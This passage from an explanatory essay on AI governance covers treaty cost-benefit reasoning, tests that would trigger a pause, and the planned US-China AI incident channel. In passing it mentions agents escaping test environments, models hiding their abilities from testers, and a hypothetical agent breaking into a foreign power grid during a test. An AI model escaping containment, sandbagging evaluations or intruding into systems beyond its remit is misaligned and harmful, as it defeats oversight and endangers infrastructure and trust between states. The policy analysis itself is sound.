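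Critics can also ask why governments should give up likely benefits to avoid a danger that nobody can measure. The UN's scientific panel has not estimated whether or when a severe loss of control will happen. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. His opinion deserves attention because Meta is building such technology, but it is not an estimate of probability.

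Whether a treaty that delays development is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it would reduce the chance of permanently losing control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would deprive the world of 1 unit of benefit and a permanent loss of control would deprive it of 1,000. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. An expert who expects a two-point reduction should support the treaty, while one who expects a reduction of 0.01 points, or who thinks development would move to less careful countries, should oppose it. No existing evidence can show which of them is right.

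Governments could partly avoid this dispute by building the inspection system first and agreeing that a cap will apply only if tests show a specified danger. For example, they might require a pause once agents escape a realistic test environment in more than 1% of runs. Sceptics would lose little if the danger never appeared. The arrangement depends on models not hiding their abilities from testers and on companies sharing the results. But counting chips and training inspectors will take years in any case, so there is a good argument for starting before governments agree about the risk.

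### The US-China incident channel

The presidents of the United States and China agreed to launch a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

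After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the incident channel late on 25 September, and the dialogue was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in similar terms but kept the term "artificial intelligence" where the White House now says "super intelligence".

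If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese electricity operator's network during a test, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Through the channel, the US government could say that a test had gone wrong and that the company had stopped the agent.

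A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so to be believed, Washington would have to include evidence that Beijing could compare with its own records, such as the times and addresses of the agent's connections. Washington would also have to know about the incident, so the channel would depend on developers noticing and reporting what their agents did. OpenAI took almost three months to do this after the Medicare breach.

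The two governments had settled few of these details by the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed the channel at a gala in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary mentioned neither subject. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

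The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough at the summit on 19 November, although they promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. The US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week.

Those restrictions are probably the biggest obstacle to a wider agreement, because China wants them lifted and many in Washington consider them essential. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. Rejecting such deals would also rule out much of what Trager and colleagues propose, since access to chips is one of the main rewards for certification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty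 for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Modest arrangements have a better record. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum based on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Tsinghua CISS thinks the Hugging Face incident made sustained communication more vital.

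Political disputes can still cut communication when it matters most. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They will need to agree to keep the AI channel open during disputes, perhaps with technical staff on both sides who can exchange data without waiting for their leaders.

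Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They could make the channel useful without addressing the dispute over chips, for example by agreeing to report within 24 hours any AI agent known to have entered the other country's systems.
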